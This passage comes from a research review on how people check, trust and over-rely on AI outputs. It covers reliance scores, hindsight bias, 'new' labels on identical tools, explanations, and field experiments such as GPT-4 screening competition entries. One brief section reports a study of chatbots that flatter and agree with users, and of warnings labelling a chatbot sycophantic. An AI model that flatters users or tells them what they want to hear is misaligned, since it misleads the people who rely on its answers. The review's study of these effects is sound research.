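Optimism about a new system should raise the criterion, since a reviewer who thinks errors are rare will want stronger evidence before objecting. But it could also lower d′ if the reviewer stops opening sources and so has less evidence. A change in either number is therefore only indirect evidence about checking.

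### Movement towards the AI's answer

If people answer before and after they see the AI's answer, a researcher can measure how far they move:

(final answer − first answer) ÷ (AI's answer − first answer)

Someone who estimates that a repair will take 10 days, sees the AI's estimate of 20 and settles on 15 has moved halfway to the AI's estimate. The score is the same whether the person deferred to the AI or looked up similar repairs and found that they take 15 days.

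In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When residents changed a mammogram's category, some said the AI had flagged something they had missed, and others said they trusted it more than their own judgement. Only the first reason suggests that they looked at the image again.

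In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) recorded first answers in a quiz tournament. Teams of experienced players agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AI teammates, and then gave a final answer. They gave up a right answer for a wrong AI suggestion 1.7% of the time, and missed 3.9% of their opportunities to adopt a right one, which is called under-reliance. The rate of under-reliance rose to 64.5% when one of the AIs agreed with the team's wrong answer.

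The method can't detect reliance when the person's first answer already matches the AI's. It can also hide people's ability to spot errors. In *EduPanel*, the experts' agreement ratings showed that they could often tell when the AI was wrong, but they revised 21% of their own ratings when it was wrong and 17% when it was right. The revisions alone would have suggested that they could hardly tell the difference. Asking for a first answer may also change how people treat the AI's answer. Green and Chen found that people performed best when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the system's recommendation.

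### What people say about trust and checking

Questionnaires are the easiest measure to collect but the least direct evidence of behaviour. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge the fat content of meals from photographs with the help of a simulated AI. The AI explained its advice either by showing similar meals or by listing the ingredients it had recognised. People trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients, and 63% preferred that version. But when the AI was wrong, they gave the right answer 48% of the time with the list, compared with 63% with the similar meals. A designer relying on the trust ratings would have chosen the version that led people to catch fewer of the AI's errors.

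Trust ratings sometimes match people's behavior. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, people who accepted more of the AI's answers also trusted it more. The researchers suggest that people may have accepted the answers first, then inferred from how often they did so that the AI must be accurate. If so, the ratings would result from poor checking and could not explain it.

User satisfaction is a poor guide to how much people check AI answers. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to assess the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. Hover and click rates for references stayed below 25% for every system, though satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. The students may have read some references without moving the cursor over them, which these rates would miss.

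Researchers can also ask people to report their own checking. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 38% of participants said they always verify a language model's output, compared with 13% in Kelley and colleagues' survey. The participants and the way they were asked differed between the two studies, so the gap doesn't show that either group exaggerated. Neither study can show what participants counted as verifying. One participant in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment reported careful web searches and great confidence, but got 50% of the yes-or-no questions right, no better than chance.

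### Designs that isolate each bias

Even with a perfect log of the checks people made, researchers could not tell why they skipped others. To isolate a bias, researchers have to change the suspected cause and keep everything else the same.

To measure optimism about newer systems, researchers give all participants the same outputs, errors included, and change only the label. One group might be told that the answers come from a newly released model and another that they come from last year's model, while a third is told nothing about the model's age. If the first group opens fewer sources than the others, the label must be the reason, because the answers are equally accurate.

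If people check a model's output less when the model is labeled new, that alone does not prove bias, because the label is some evidence of accuracy. A stronger experiment tells every group the measured error rate. People who still check less because the model is new are giving its newness more weight than it deserves.

**For hindsight bias**, the researcher asks people for an estimate, later shows the answer to half of them, and then asks everyone to recall their original estimate. Suppose travellers first give an average probability of 30% that the passport rule is three months. A week later, those who have just read an AI summary giving three months recall having said 45%, while those who have not seen it recall 33%. The hindsight score is:

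(45 − 30) − (33 − 30) = 12 percentage points

Subtracting the second group's change removes ordinary forgetting. The answer shown doesn't have to be true, because the score measures how far people's memories move towards whatever they read. In a variant that doesn't depend on memory, people who have seen the answer say what they would have estimated without it, and the researcher compares their estimates with those of people who haven't seen it.

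A score of 12 points would show hindsight bias, but not that people checked less. To measure that, the researcher would have to record who opened the source. Even if the people with the largest shifts opened it least, the shifts and the lack of checking could both result from finding the AI persuasive. The study would also need a group that never made a first estimate, because making one could itself prompt people to check.

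To measure status-quo bias, researchers give people the same choice with different defaults. For example, half might start with the source open beside the AI's answer and half with it closed. Anyone can open or close it with one click. If 70% of the first group end up with the source open and 30% of the second, the default has changed what people do. A third group that has to choose before starting would show how many people want the source open when there is no default.

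Some of the difference could still come from laziness about clicking, or from a belief that the default is a recommendation. People may also have a source open without reading it, so the design works best with eye-tracking or planted errors. Researchers can test the effect of a long routine by announcing a change that makes the tool's old track record irrelevant and seeing whether people start checking again.

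### Problems with the experiments

Long experiments may create the complacency they are meant to measure. *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2023) lists earlier studies that gave each person 20 to 50 tasks. In its own experiment, 47 participants judged people's occupations from 50 short biographies, with AI predictions that were wrong once in every block of five. Among participants who did all 50 in one session, the fitted rate of agreement with wrong predictions rose from about 47% in the first block to 60% in the last, and the time per task fell from about 24 seconds to 10.

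Either boredom or growing trust in the AI could explain this. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues had some participants do the blocks in ten short sessions at least an hour apart. The result was unclear. These participants were more over-reliant on average, but over-reliance rose during the study among those who saw explanations and fell slightly among those who didn't. The short sessions may have been at least as tiresome as one long one, since participants complained about how many there were. They also took longer per task, possibly because they were using small phone screens, which is another reason to be wary of time as a measure of checking.

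Planted errors are often much more common than real ones. Half of the answers were wrong in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, and a quarter of the recommendations were wrong in Han and colleagues'. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, makes a similar criticism of a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which the suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases. The system was simulated, and ten cases with correct suggestions came first to establish its credibility. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a newly developed product, but no group saw a different label, so the experiment can't show whether newness mattered.

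The formula for β shows why the error rate matters. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, a reviewer should object whenever the evidence favours an error if half the outputs are wrong, but only when it does so by at least 99 to 1 if 1% are wrong. People who catch most errors in an experiment may therefore reasonably catch far fewer at work, where errors are rarer. But using a realistic error rate makes experiments much longer. At 1%, a researcher needs 1,000 outputs to include ten errors, and reviewers may well be bored by the end.

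Another problem is that some studies use proxy tasks, which test how well people understand an AI instead of how well they make decisions with its help. Buçinca and colleagues also ran a version of the meal experiment in which people predicted what the AI would decide. In that version, 62% preferred the AI that showed similar meals, the reverse of the preference in the real task. Predicting an AI's decision requires people to think about its explanation, which they can ignore when making their own decision.

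When 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the proxy task. Talking through their reasoning may have made them think harder about the explanations. Using think-aloud sessions to observe checking may therefore increase it. Villavicencio and colleagues raise a similar concern about the prominent search tools in their experiment.

In online studies, participants may use their own chatbots to do some of the work. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) recommends tracking keystrokes, mouse movements and window switches to detect this, but warns that recording which pages people visit may break legal or institutional rules. Window switches alone don't detect chatbot use reliably. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a rule based on frequent tab switches identified suspected chatbot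 use with about 80% accuracy, but produced many false positives and false negatives. In a study of checking, researchers could mistake a switch to a chatbot for a visit to a source.

### Scoring proposals from 2026

Peh and colleagues propose a work-sample test in which job candidates do realistic tasks with a live AI assistant. In one format, the candidate checks a draft that contains planted errors alongside statements that are surprising but true. Catching the errors and leaving correct content alone are separate objectives, and a candidate who misses too many errors or changes too much correct content does not pass. Speed does not count towards the score, because a candidate who submits the AI's work unread will always be the fastest.

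Checking is difficult to measure because candidates can use the AI to do it. When the source was included in the task, the AI corrected every planted error in all 15 trial runs. Peh and colleagues define a question's "AI floor" as the success rate of the best effortless strategy, such as pasting in the task and submitting the reply. For a candidate whose ability matches the question's difficulty, it takes three questions with a floor of 50% to provide as much information as one with a floor of zero. Some questions are therefore about candidates' own work and are answered after the AI has been switched off.

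Planting errors was also harder than expected. The AI refused all five times it was told to state a falsehood, so the designers use code to insert the errors into its finished replies.

All the evidence for the test so far comes from simulated candidates. Of the 155 who copied the AI's work, only one reached the passing standard. Those told to over-check mostly behaved carefully instead, so they provided little evidence on whether the test penalises excessive suspicion. Peh and colleagues work for the institute that is developing the test as a commercial product.

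Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose measures for a person and an AI working together. One is the gain over whichever does better alone:

(team's score − better solo score) ÷ better solo score

Suppose A and B would each get 70% right alone, and that they change every output they flag, correcting the wrong ones and making the right ones wrong. The AI alone gets 90% right. B and the AI together get 92%, a gain of about 2% over the AI alone, while A and the AI get 80%, a loss of about 11%. The measure doesn't account for stakes, so B scores higher even when the $500 flights make A the better reviewer.

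Di Santi and Florida also propose periodically testing people without the AI to track how their performance changes. This could reveal whether people are losing the knowledge they need to notice errors. Di Santi and Florida have tried their measures only in a computer simulation.

Their "dependency ratio" is the AI's solo score divided by the team's score, and they describe values from 0.8 to 1 as AI-dominated, with a risk of delegation. The ratio would be misleading as a measure of checking, because a reviewer who checked all 100 outputs and fixed all ten errors without introducing new ones would have a ratio of 90 ÷ 100, or 0.9, which is in the AI-dominated range.

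## Experiments that change only how a system is described

If people are biased towards newer systems, the bias should show up when the system stays the same and only its description changes. Researchers have tested this with labels such as "new", "advanced" and "AI-assisted". The labels usually raise people's expectations of a tool and sometimes their ratings of it. Their effect on behaviour is less consistent, and there is almost no evidence on whether they change how often people check a tool's output.

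### A "new" label on an identical tool

Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026), in *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, gave 48 people four pairs of tools: computer mice, keyboards, search engines and AI chatbots. The two tools in each pair worked identically and differed only in superficial features, such as colour and font, and in whether they were labelled "old" or "new". The researchers rotated the labels, the appearance and the order of use so that the "new" version had no other advantage.

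Up to 77% of participants (about 37 of 48) preferred the version labeled "new", depending on the pair. If the label made no difference, about 24 would have been expected to prefer it. Labeling the search engine "new" raised its ratings by up to 7.1%.

The chatbot ratings were more closely related to people's preferences than to the label. Participants rated the chatbot they preferred up to 11.6% higher than the other. This is hard to interpret, because a preference and a rating are two ways of stating the same opinion. The label may have affected the ratings indirectly, by making people prefer the "new" chatbot, but the ratings alone don't show that it did.

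Ma and colleagues also measured technology readiness, which is how inclined a person is to take up new technology. It predicted how skilled people were with the tools, but it did not reduce the label's effect on their judgement. Technology readiness is different from a favourable attitude to AI, which may predict how many of an AI's errors people miss.

The label also had a modest effect on performance. People missed the target 9.7% less often with the "new" mouse and made up to 7.2% fewer errors on the "new" keyboard. Perhaps they took more care with a tool they thought was new. If the same happened with AI answers, a "new" label could lead people to check more, the opposite of what the optimism account predicts.

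The mouse result may not be robust, though. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 students use an ordinary mouse under three descriptions: no support, support from a predictive AI, and support from an AI that read their heart rate and sweat. The students expected to do better with both "AI" mice, but their speed, accuracy, and ratings of workload and usability did not differ across the three descriptions. The study was only large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, and "AI-assisted" does not mean quite the same as "new".

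Participants may also have expressed these preferences to help the researchers. Ma and colleagues cite an experiment in which people chose between two identical options and tended to prefer the one they believed the researcher had made. Someone who sees an "old" and a "new" version in a university laboratory can easily guess which one the researchers built. Any part of the effect that comes from wanting to help the researchers should disappear when people use a tool at home.

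### An "advanced" model with the same feedback

A study of job-interview training came closer to measuring reliance. In *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description*, Chu, Karcz and colleagues (2025) gave 42 students feedback on a practice interview and told them it came from an AI. Trained researchers had actually scored every interview by hand, using the same method for everyone.

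Each student answered 13 interview questions on a video call. In a second session, 2 to 12 days later, they rated six of their own answers from 0 to 100 for conciseness and for signs of anxiety. They then read a description of the AI and had to pass a quiz on it to continue. Finally, they rated twelve answers, including the same six, with the AI's scores in view.

Half the students read that a graduate student had built the AI, using a decision tree (a simple kind of model) and 150 interview transcripts. The other half read that Meta had built it, using a deep neural network, 63 million news articles and more than 100 interview transcripts. The first description also listed the model's complexity as "Basic", and the second listed it as "Advanced".

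Students who read the advanced description moved their ratings further towards the system's (r = 0.44, p = 0.004). The average ranks in the paper imply that a randomly chosen student from this group would have moved more than one from the other group about 76% of the time. The advanced group also agreed more with the AI's written advice (p = 0.031) and was more willing to apply it (p = 0.044), but neither of these two results would remain significant after a standard correction for the study's six comparisons.

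Reported trust did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.27). With 21 students in each, a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected.

The students' ratings do not show how much they checked. The transcript of each answer was on the same screen as the AI's score, so a student who changed a rating might have reread the answer first or might have just copied the AI. The feedback also contained no planted errors. Chu and colleagues are confident that its quality was reasonably high, so students who moved towards it may often have improved their ratings. The advanced group may have relied on the AI about as much as it should have, and the basic group too little.

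The study doesn't isolate the effect of newness either, because the descriptions differed in developer, method and data at once. A student who expects more from Meta than from a graduate student's project may be reasoning well. The participants came from computer science courses, so they knew enough to be impressed by the technical details, and Chu and colleagues suggest that the effect may exist only in people with that knowledge.

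### Why a description raises expectations

One older explanation is that people expect automation to be nearly perfect before they have seen any evidence about it. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues developed this idea in the early 2000s, in experiments where people searched images for a target with help from a simulated aid. If they are right, people should be unusually disappointed when an automated system fails.

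Studies of AI placebos support the first prediction. The AI in these studies does not exist, so any benefit that people expect or report comes from the description. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments, with 369 and 100 people, in which participants solved word puzzles. Some were falsely told that an AI would adjust the difficulty to suit them, for example by analysing their faces through a webcam. Participants expected to do better with the AI and thought afterwards that it had helped, but the descriptions had no significant effect on their error rates.

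Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, tried to lower expectations instead. Their 64 participants had to identify letters that flashed on a screen, with and without an imaginary AI that supposedly adapted the task to their stress levels. One group read that the AI improved performance and was "cutting-edge" and reliable. The other read that it worsened performance and was new, untested and risky.

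The description made little difference. Before and after the task, participants estimated on average that they would get about 142 of 200 letters right with the AI and 130 without it. Their accuracy was 90.1% with the AI and 89.4% without. Only 27 of the 64 said afterwards that they had fully believed in the AI, so some of the optimism may have been politeness.

In an online follow-up, 90 people read the negative description, and about half of them had to answer every question about it correctly before continuing. This group no longer expected to get more letters right with the AI. They were still slightly optimistic about their overall performance, at 4.6 on a scale where 4 was neutral, compared with 5.1 for the others. Some of the optimism therefore seems to come from not taking in the warning, and users of ordinary AI products rarely have to show that they have understood the disclaimer.

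### Whether higher expectations change behaviour

The largest of these experiments did not find the expected overall effect, that people accept an AI's answers more readily when they expect more of it. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, showed people short videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. In a first study of 470 people, those who saw the tool video trusted the models' outputs more than those who saw the companion video.

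In a second study, 604 people answered eight difficult factual questions with the help of a fictitious AI that was wrong half the time. They agreed with it in 74% to 77% of cases, regardless of which video they had seen, if any.

The machine video did make people less likely to agree with one kind of answer, those that contradicted themselves. Half of the AI's answers did so, for example by saying that divers can visit a sunken city and then that diving there is banned. People who had seen the machine video agreed with 57% of these answers, compared with 62% across all the groups. The answers had no sources, so looking for contradictions was one of the few ways to check them. This is some evidence that a description can affect whether people notice a problem or act on it, but not that it made them more accurate, because a self-contradictory answer could still start from the right conclusion.

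Other labels have also changed opinions more than behaviour:

- von Felten and colleagues cite an experiment in which calling an ordinary statistical model "AI" changed how people saw it but not how much they took its advice.
- In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a banner warned people throughout a conversation that the chatbot was sycophantic, meaning prone to flattery and agreement. Trust fell by less than a fifth of a standard deviation, and the warning had little effect on how far the AI's advice swayed people.
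- Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, let 365 people choose between a large language model and a smaller, "eco-friendly" one. Those who chose the small model were less satisfied with it but wrote similar prompts. Because they chose for themselves, the two groups may have differed from the start.

By contrast, *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems* (2026) found that people were more likely to follow advice labelled as coming from an "algorithm" than from a "chatbot". The label affected behaviour, but a preference for whatever seems newest should have produced the opposite result, since "algorithm" is arguably the older-sounding word.

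Chu and colleagues found a comparatively large shift in ratings. This may be because their descriptions were about competence, such as who built the model and from what data, while the videos were about what kind of thing a language model is. Chance may also explain the difference, because a study with 42 people can detect only large effects, so any effect it finds is more likely to be overestimated than underestimated.

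### What happens after visible errors

The strongest evidence against lasting optimism is algorithm aversion, the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it does better than the alternative. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels for AI-generated images, summarises earlier research in which people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster who made the same error. Participants in its own focus groups were similarly unforgiving of incorrect labels.

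Aversion fits Dzindolet's account fairly well, since someone who expects near-perfection will be surprised by even one error. Chu and colleagues report that participants in Dzindolet's experiments quickly lost trust in the aid after seeing it make mistakes, but that explaining the mistakes could prevent this. Dzindolet's team warned that the trust people kept may have been unwarranted.

In another experiment that Chu and colleagues describe, early errors caused a lasting drop in people's reliance on a system, while later errors caused only a brief one. People may therefore check a new model more closely if it makes an obvious mistake on its first day than if it makes the same mistake after six months.

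All of this depends on people seeing the error. Users often never learn of the mistakes they missed, so they can stay optimistic about a system even when its error rate is fairly high.

### How people respond to real model updates

Outside the laboratory, a new label usually comes with a different model. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) studied a real update without telling participants which model they were using or when it changed. They asked 252 people to identify soldiers in photographs from the American Civil War. For each photograph, one of two Microsoft facial recognition models, released in 2017 and 2021, suggested possible matches. Participants could open any suggestion next to the original to compare the faces, and the researchers counted these comparisons.

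The newer model was much better. It found 76% of the correct matches, compared with 54% for the older one, and returned an average of 20 suggestions instead of 378. Participants' judgments of whether the model had changed since the previous photograph were still correct only 49% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

Participants did respond to the model's quality. On a scale from −100 to 100, they rated the newer model's accuracy at 34 on average and the older one's at 18. They also made about one fewer comparison per photograph with the newer model and spent 17 seconds less on the search. That may have been reasonable, since they had far fewer suggestions to look through. But they were no better at rejecting bad suggestions. When there was no correct match, they wrongly accepted 27.5% of candidates from the newer model and 25.4% from the older one, not a significant difference.

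Mohanty and colleagues also tested whether people behaved differently when they believed that the model had changed. Opening two faces side by side to compare them is a form of checking, so this is the closest any of these studies comes to testing whether beliefs about a model's version affect checking. The belief made almost no difference. People who thought the model had changed made 0.24 more comparisons, which was well within chance, and scrolled through about two more suggestions, which was barely significant.

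This is weak evidence about optimism because a person who thinks the model has changed may not think it has improved. The task also required at least three comparisons for every photograph, and the average was only about five, which limited how far checking could fall.

A second study did use the labels "old" and "new". Ten experienced users of a website for identifying Civil War photographs could switch between the same two models, and kept diaries for two weeks. They favoured the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and both for 19. The new model was better, so this preference need not be a bias. Some of their beliefs about it were less well founded. One user thought it had started reading words written on the photographs, and some thought it was faster, although both models took the same time. The researchers did not log how often users scrolled or switched models, so the diaries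 can't show whether the label affected checking.

People do not always notice when an update makes a system worse. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting an AI after an update reduced its performance. It also cites a finding that simply telling people about an update can help restore trust after a failure. Announcing a new version could therefore undo some of the caution people learned from the old version's mistakes, whether or not the new version fixed them.

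### Separating the label from the model

Hearing that a model is new can justify some extra confidence. Suppose the AI summaries in the passport example are wrong 5% of the time, and the traveller learns that the search engine has a new model. From past updates, the traveller reckons there is an 80% chance that the error rate has halved to 2.5% and a 20% chance that it has risen to 8%. The best estimate is now:

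0.8 × 2.5% + 0.2 × 8% = 3.6%

The traveller should lower the estimate from 5% to 3.6%. A $10 check is worthwhile above 2.5%, so the traveller should still open the link. A traveller who drops to 2% and skips the check has given the label too much weight, but only the drop from 3.6% to 2% is bias. Someone who had seen a better run of updates could justify a larger drop.

None of the experiments makes this distinction. Ma and colleagues changed only the label, so they could show that it mattered, but not how much confidence the label would have justified if true. In their main experiment, Mohanty and colleagues changed the model without labeling it, and found that people's ratings respond to real improvements even when nobody announces them.

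No published experiment appears to have labeled the same AI answers "old" or "new" and then recorded whether people opened a source, ran a test or redid a calculation. The claim that optimism about newer systems reduces checking is therefore inferred from preferences, ratings and agreement.

A good test would vary the label and the model separately, so that some people get the worse model with the "new" label. Mohanty and colleagues suggest a similar test, in which researchers present a worse model as an improvement to see whether people still favour it. Logging people's checks would show whether they checked less because of the label, the better answers, or both.

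The experiment would also have to be much larger than most so far. Suppose 30% of people open a source when an answer carries the "old" label and 25% do when it carries the "new" one. With one answer per person, a researcher would need about 1,250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A study with 42 or 48 participants would probably miss it.

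## Experiments on explanations and hindsight

An explanation that comes with an AI's answer can change how obvious the answer seems. Psychologists have evidence that a fitting explanation strengthens hindsight bias, and AI researchers have found that explanations sometimes lead people to accept more wrong outputs. None of the AI experiments described below measured hindsight bias, so they do not show that it caused this effect, and most of their results have simpler possible causes.

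### The components of hindsight bias

*Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues, 2016) traces the first experiment to an article by the psychologist Paul Meehl about clinicians who, after learning how a case had ended, felt they had known all along. Baruch Fischhoff, then a graduate student, suspected that people do the same with politics. Before President Nixon's trip to China and the Soviet Union, he and a colleague, Beyth, asked people to rate how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. After the trip, they asked the same people to recall their ratings. The recalled ratings were closer to what had happened than the original ones. People who had thought a meeting with Mao unlikely remembered thinking it likely.

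In another 1975 paper, Fischhoff argued that people absorb a correct answer into memory automatically, probably without effort or awareness. Later experiments supported this by finding the bias even in people who had been warned about it and tried to avoid it. But other results suggest that "automatically" is too strong. The bias disappears if people learn that the answer they were given is unreliable. It also shrank or vanished in two experiments that distracted people, for example by having them rehearse an eight-digit number. The participants were distracted both when they received the answer and when they recalled their own, so it is unclear which step the distraction affected. If the result carries over to AI, a reviewer rushing through drafts may show less hindsight bias than someone reading a single answer at leisure, though the reviewer has other reasons to skip checks.

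Neal Roese and Kathleen Vohs divide hindsight bias into three components, which can occur in any combination. Bernstein and colleagues give a phrase for each:

- memory distortion ("I said it would happen")
- inevitability ("It had to happen")
- foreseeability ("I knew it would happen")

Memory distortion seldom applies to someone reading an AI's answer, because a traveller who looks up a passport rule, for example, has usually made no guess to misremember. Inevitability could matter more, because a rule that seems inevitable also seems unlikely to be wrong. Foreseeability is a belief about oneself, so it could also affect how people check later answers. A traveller who feels they already knew this rule may trust themselves to spot a mistake in the next one.

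Ackerman, Bernstein and Kumar (2020), in *Metacognitive hindsight bias*, found that people also misremember how sure they were. Participants answered general-knowledge questions set in social scenarios and rated their confidence in each answer. They then learned the correct answers to half the questions and tried to recall their original answers and confidence. Their recalled confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than their original confidence had. For example, someone who had been 70% sure of their right answers and 65% sure of their wrong ones might recall having been 75% and 50% sure.

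Such a person would overestimate how well their own doubts pick out errors, which could be a problem for people who check an AI only when its answer looks suspicious. However, the distortion in recalled confidence disappeared in the second experiment when the researchers promised participants anonymity. Someone alone with a chatbot may be more like the anonymous participants than the others.

### How a reason could make an answer seem obvious

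Roese and Vohs's review *Hindsight Bias* describes two processes that an explanation could trigger. People look for a story that makes sense of what they now know, and when an outcome is easy to understand, they can wrongly conclude that it was likely all along.

Yopchick and Kim tested how explanations affect hindsight bias in a 2012 experiment that Bernstein and colleagues describe. Participants read about a fictional battle between two armies and estimated how likely someone who did not know the result would think each side was to win. Some participants knew who had won and had also read an extra fact. They overestimated how predictable the result was if the fact helped to explain the victory, such as the winners' better discipline, but not if it was irrelevant, such as the direction in which an army had marched. If the better-disciplined army had lost, the bias reversed, and their estimates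 for the actual result were lower than those of people who did not know it.

An AI answer should therefore seem more obvious when it comes with a fitting reason, while a reason that clashes with the answer could make people suspicious. Repetition may add to the effect. In a 1978 experiment, people who received the correct answer three times showed more hindsight bias than people who received it once. A chatbot repeats its answer in a similar way when it gives the answer in its first line, explains it and then restates it.

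This suggests a route by which the reason in the passport example could prevent a check:

1. The traveller reads that the rule is three months, and that three months comfortably covers a tourist stay, before making any guess.
2. The reason fits the answer, so together they make sense.
3. The traveller takes the ease of understanding them as a sign of having more or less known the rule already.
4. Nothing seems left to test, so the traveller doesn't open the consulate's page.

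*Sensible AI* (Kaur, Adar and colleagues, 2022) gives a radiology example of the first step. A radiologist checks chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19 with help from a model that highlights the parts of the image it relied on. The model highlights areas of the lungs, but also the markers that distinguish the left side of the body from the right. These markers happened to be associated with the diagnosis in the model's data, although they have nothing to do with the disease.

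A radiologist who thinks about what the model should highlight before seeing its output might realise that something is wrong, while one who sees the highlighting immediately can more easily make up a plausible story that agrees with the model. Kaur and colleagues connect this to research on how people make sense of events, including hindsight bias and the preference for a plausible account over an accurate one. The scenario is an illustration, and they do not claim that it shows cause and effect.

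Yopchick and Kim's experiment supports the second and third steps but provides no evidence for the fourth, because participants had no chance to check anything. The steps may also be in the wrong order. Participants in hindsight experiments normally believe the answer they receive, and the bias disappears when they have reason not to. A traveller who is unsure whether to trust the AI might therefore experience little hindsight bias. The answer may start to seem obvious only after the traveller has accepted it, in which case the bias would be a result of not checking rather than its cause.

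### When explanations help people catch errors

Designers hoped that explanations would increase scrutiny, because someone who sees a bad reason should reject the answer it supports. Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), using tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. The balance is important because when the AI is much better, anything that makes people agree with it more will raise their scores, whether or not they understand its reasons.

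Vasconcelos and colleagues summarise research of this kind as finding that explanations did not improve people's decisions compared with the AI's predictions alone. With explanations, people were more likely to accept the AI's predictions, right or wrong, even when humans had written the explanations. When the AI was wrong, people did worse than they would have without the AI.

Explanations might be more useful when they let people find the AI's errors, as in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues. To explain its answer, the AI highlighted a path from the start of the maze to the exit it had chosen. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so people could find the error by following the path. The explanations helped only in the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares.

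Other participants received the path as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right". They over-relied on the AI about as much as people who received no explanation. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it ever accepted a wrong answer. That group is very small, but the result suggests that people will reject an AI's answer when the error is obvious enough.

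A language model's written reason is usually more like the list of directions, since the reader has to compare it with something else to test it. It can be even less helpful when it contains no false step to find. The sentence "three months comfortably covers a tourist stay" is true of most tourists and would be just as true if the rule were six months, so rereading it would not reveal the mistake.

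The written directions did not increase over-reliance either, which is evidence against the idea that every explanation makes people trust an AI more. But a list of turns doesn't tell a story, so there is little in it that readers could find coherent or mistake for something they already knew. The maze experiments therefore provide little evidence about hindsight.

### Explanations, trust and responsibility

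In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (*Decision Support Systems*, 2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues looked at how explanations might do harm. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. About half also saw how much individual features of the car had contributed to the recommendation. The AI was originally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its input data so that half of its recommendations were wrong.

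Over the twelve tasks, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one about 1.0 times on average and from wrong to right 0.6 times, so the AI reduced the average score by about 0.4 correct answers. People who saw explanations made slightly more switches from right to wrong, but the correlation was 0.105, below the usual threshold for statistical significance with 200 people, about 0.14.

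Matschak and colleagues mainly argue that transparency helps people spot bad advice but also increases their trust in the AI and makes them feel less responsible. Participants who found the AI more transparent also considered it more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and both opinions were associated with more harmful switches. Among participants with similar opinions on both, those who found the AI more transparent made fewer harmful switches. In the researchers' statistical model, the estimated harm (0.428) outweighs the benefit (−0.255), for a net association of 0.173 with harmful switches.

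These figures are correlations between questionnaire answers and behaviour. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations, but not how transparent, competent or responsible people thought the AI was. Participants answered the questionnaire after the twelve tasks, so someone who had often followed the AI might have rated it as competent to justify doing so.

The design also makes hindsight bias unlikely, because a participant who has just valued a car at under $15,000 and then switches probably won't feel that they knew all along it was worth more. Something else, such as trust in the AI or doubt about their own answers, must have caused most of the harmful switches. Participants had good reason to doubt their answers, since they rated the task's difficulty at 5.8 out of 7.

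### Written reasons in an innovation competition

*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that funds social enterprises. This experiment is more relevant to chatbots because its explanations were prose written by a language model. The 228 participants included 72 staff, reviewers or others affiliated with the programme, and the rest were mostly university students. They screened 48 real entries to a competition on health equity, deciding whether each should go on to the next round, with a timer counting down from two and a half minutes.

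Each person worked under two of three conditions: no AI recommendations, GPT-4's pass-or-fail verdicts on the entry for five criteria, or those verdicts with a written rationale for each. Lane and colleagues describe the rationales, which did not reveal the model's inner workings, as plausible text produced by the same process as the verdicts. They also note that the model could assess the same entry differently if it ran again.

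The screeners passed 68% of entries without help, 62% with the bare recommendations and 57% with the rationales. GPT-4 recommended passing only 42%, so both kinds of help moved people towards its judgements. The effect of the rationale depended on the type of criterion. MIT Solve's staff regarded three criteria as objective, including whether the entry had at least reached the prototype stage, and the other two as subjective, including whether the entry was good enough to be worth an external reviewer's time.

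| GPT-4's grounds for rejection | Rejected without AI | With bare recommendation | With rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Subjective | 24% | 44% | 56% |

For objective rejections, the small difference between the two AI conditions could easily be due to chance. For subjective rejections, the rationale raised agreement by about 12 percentage points (p = 0.006). Experts and non-experts responded similarly.

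A screener can check whether an application describes a prototype, but can't look up whether the entry is good enough. This might explain why the rationales influenced subjective judgements more, although it doesn't show that the influence was harmful. The screeners were more lenient than the organisers, who wanted to eliminate over half of the entries, so agreeing with some of GPT-4's rejections could have improved the screeners' decisions.

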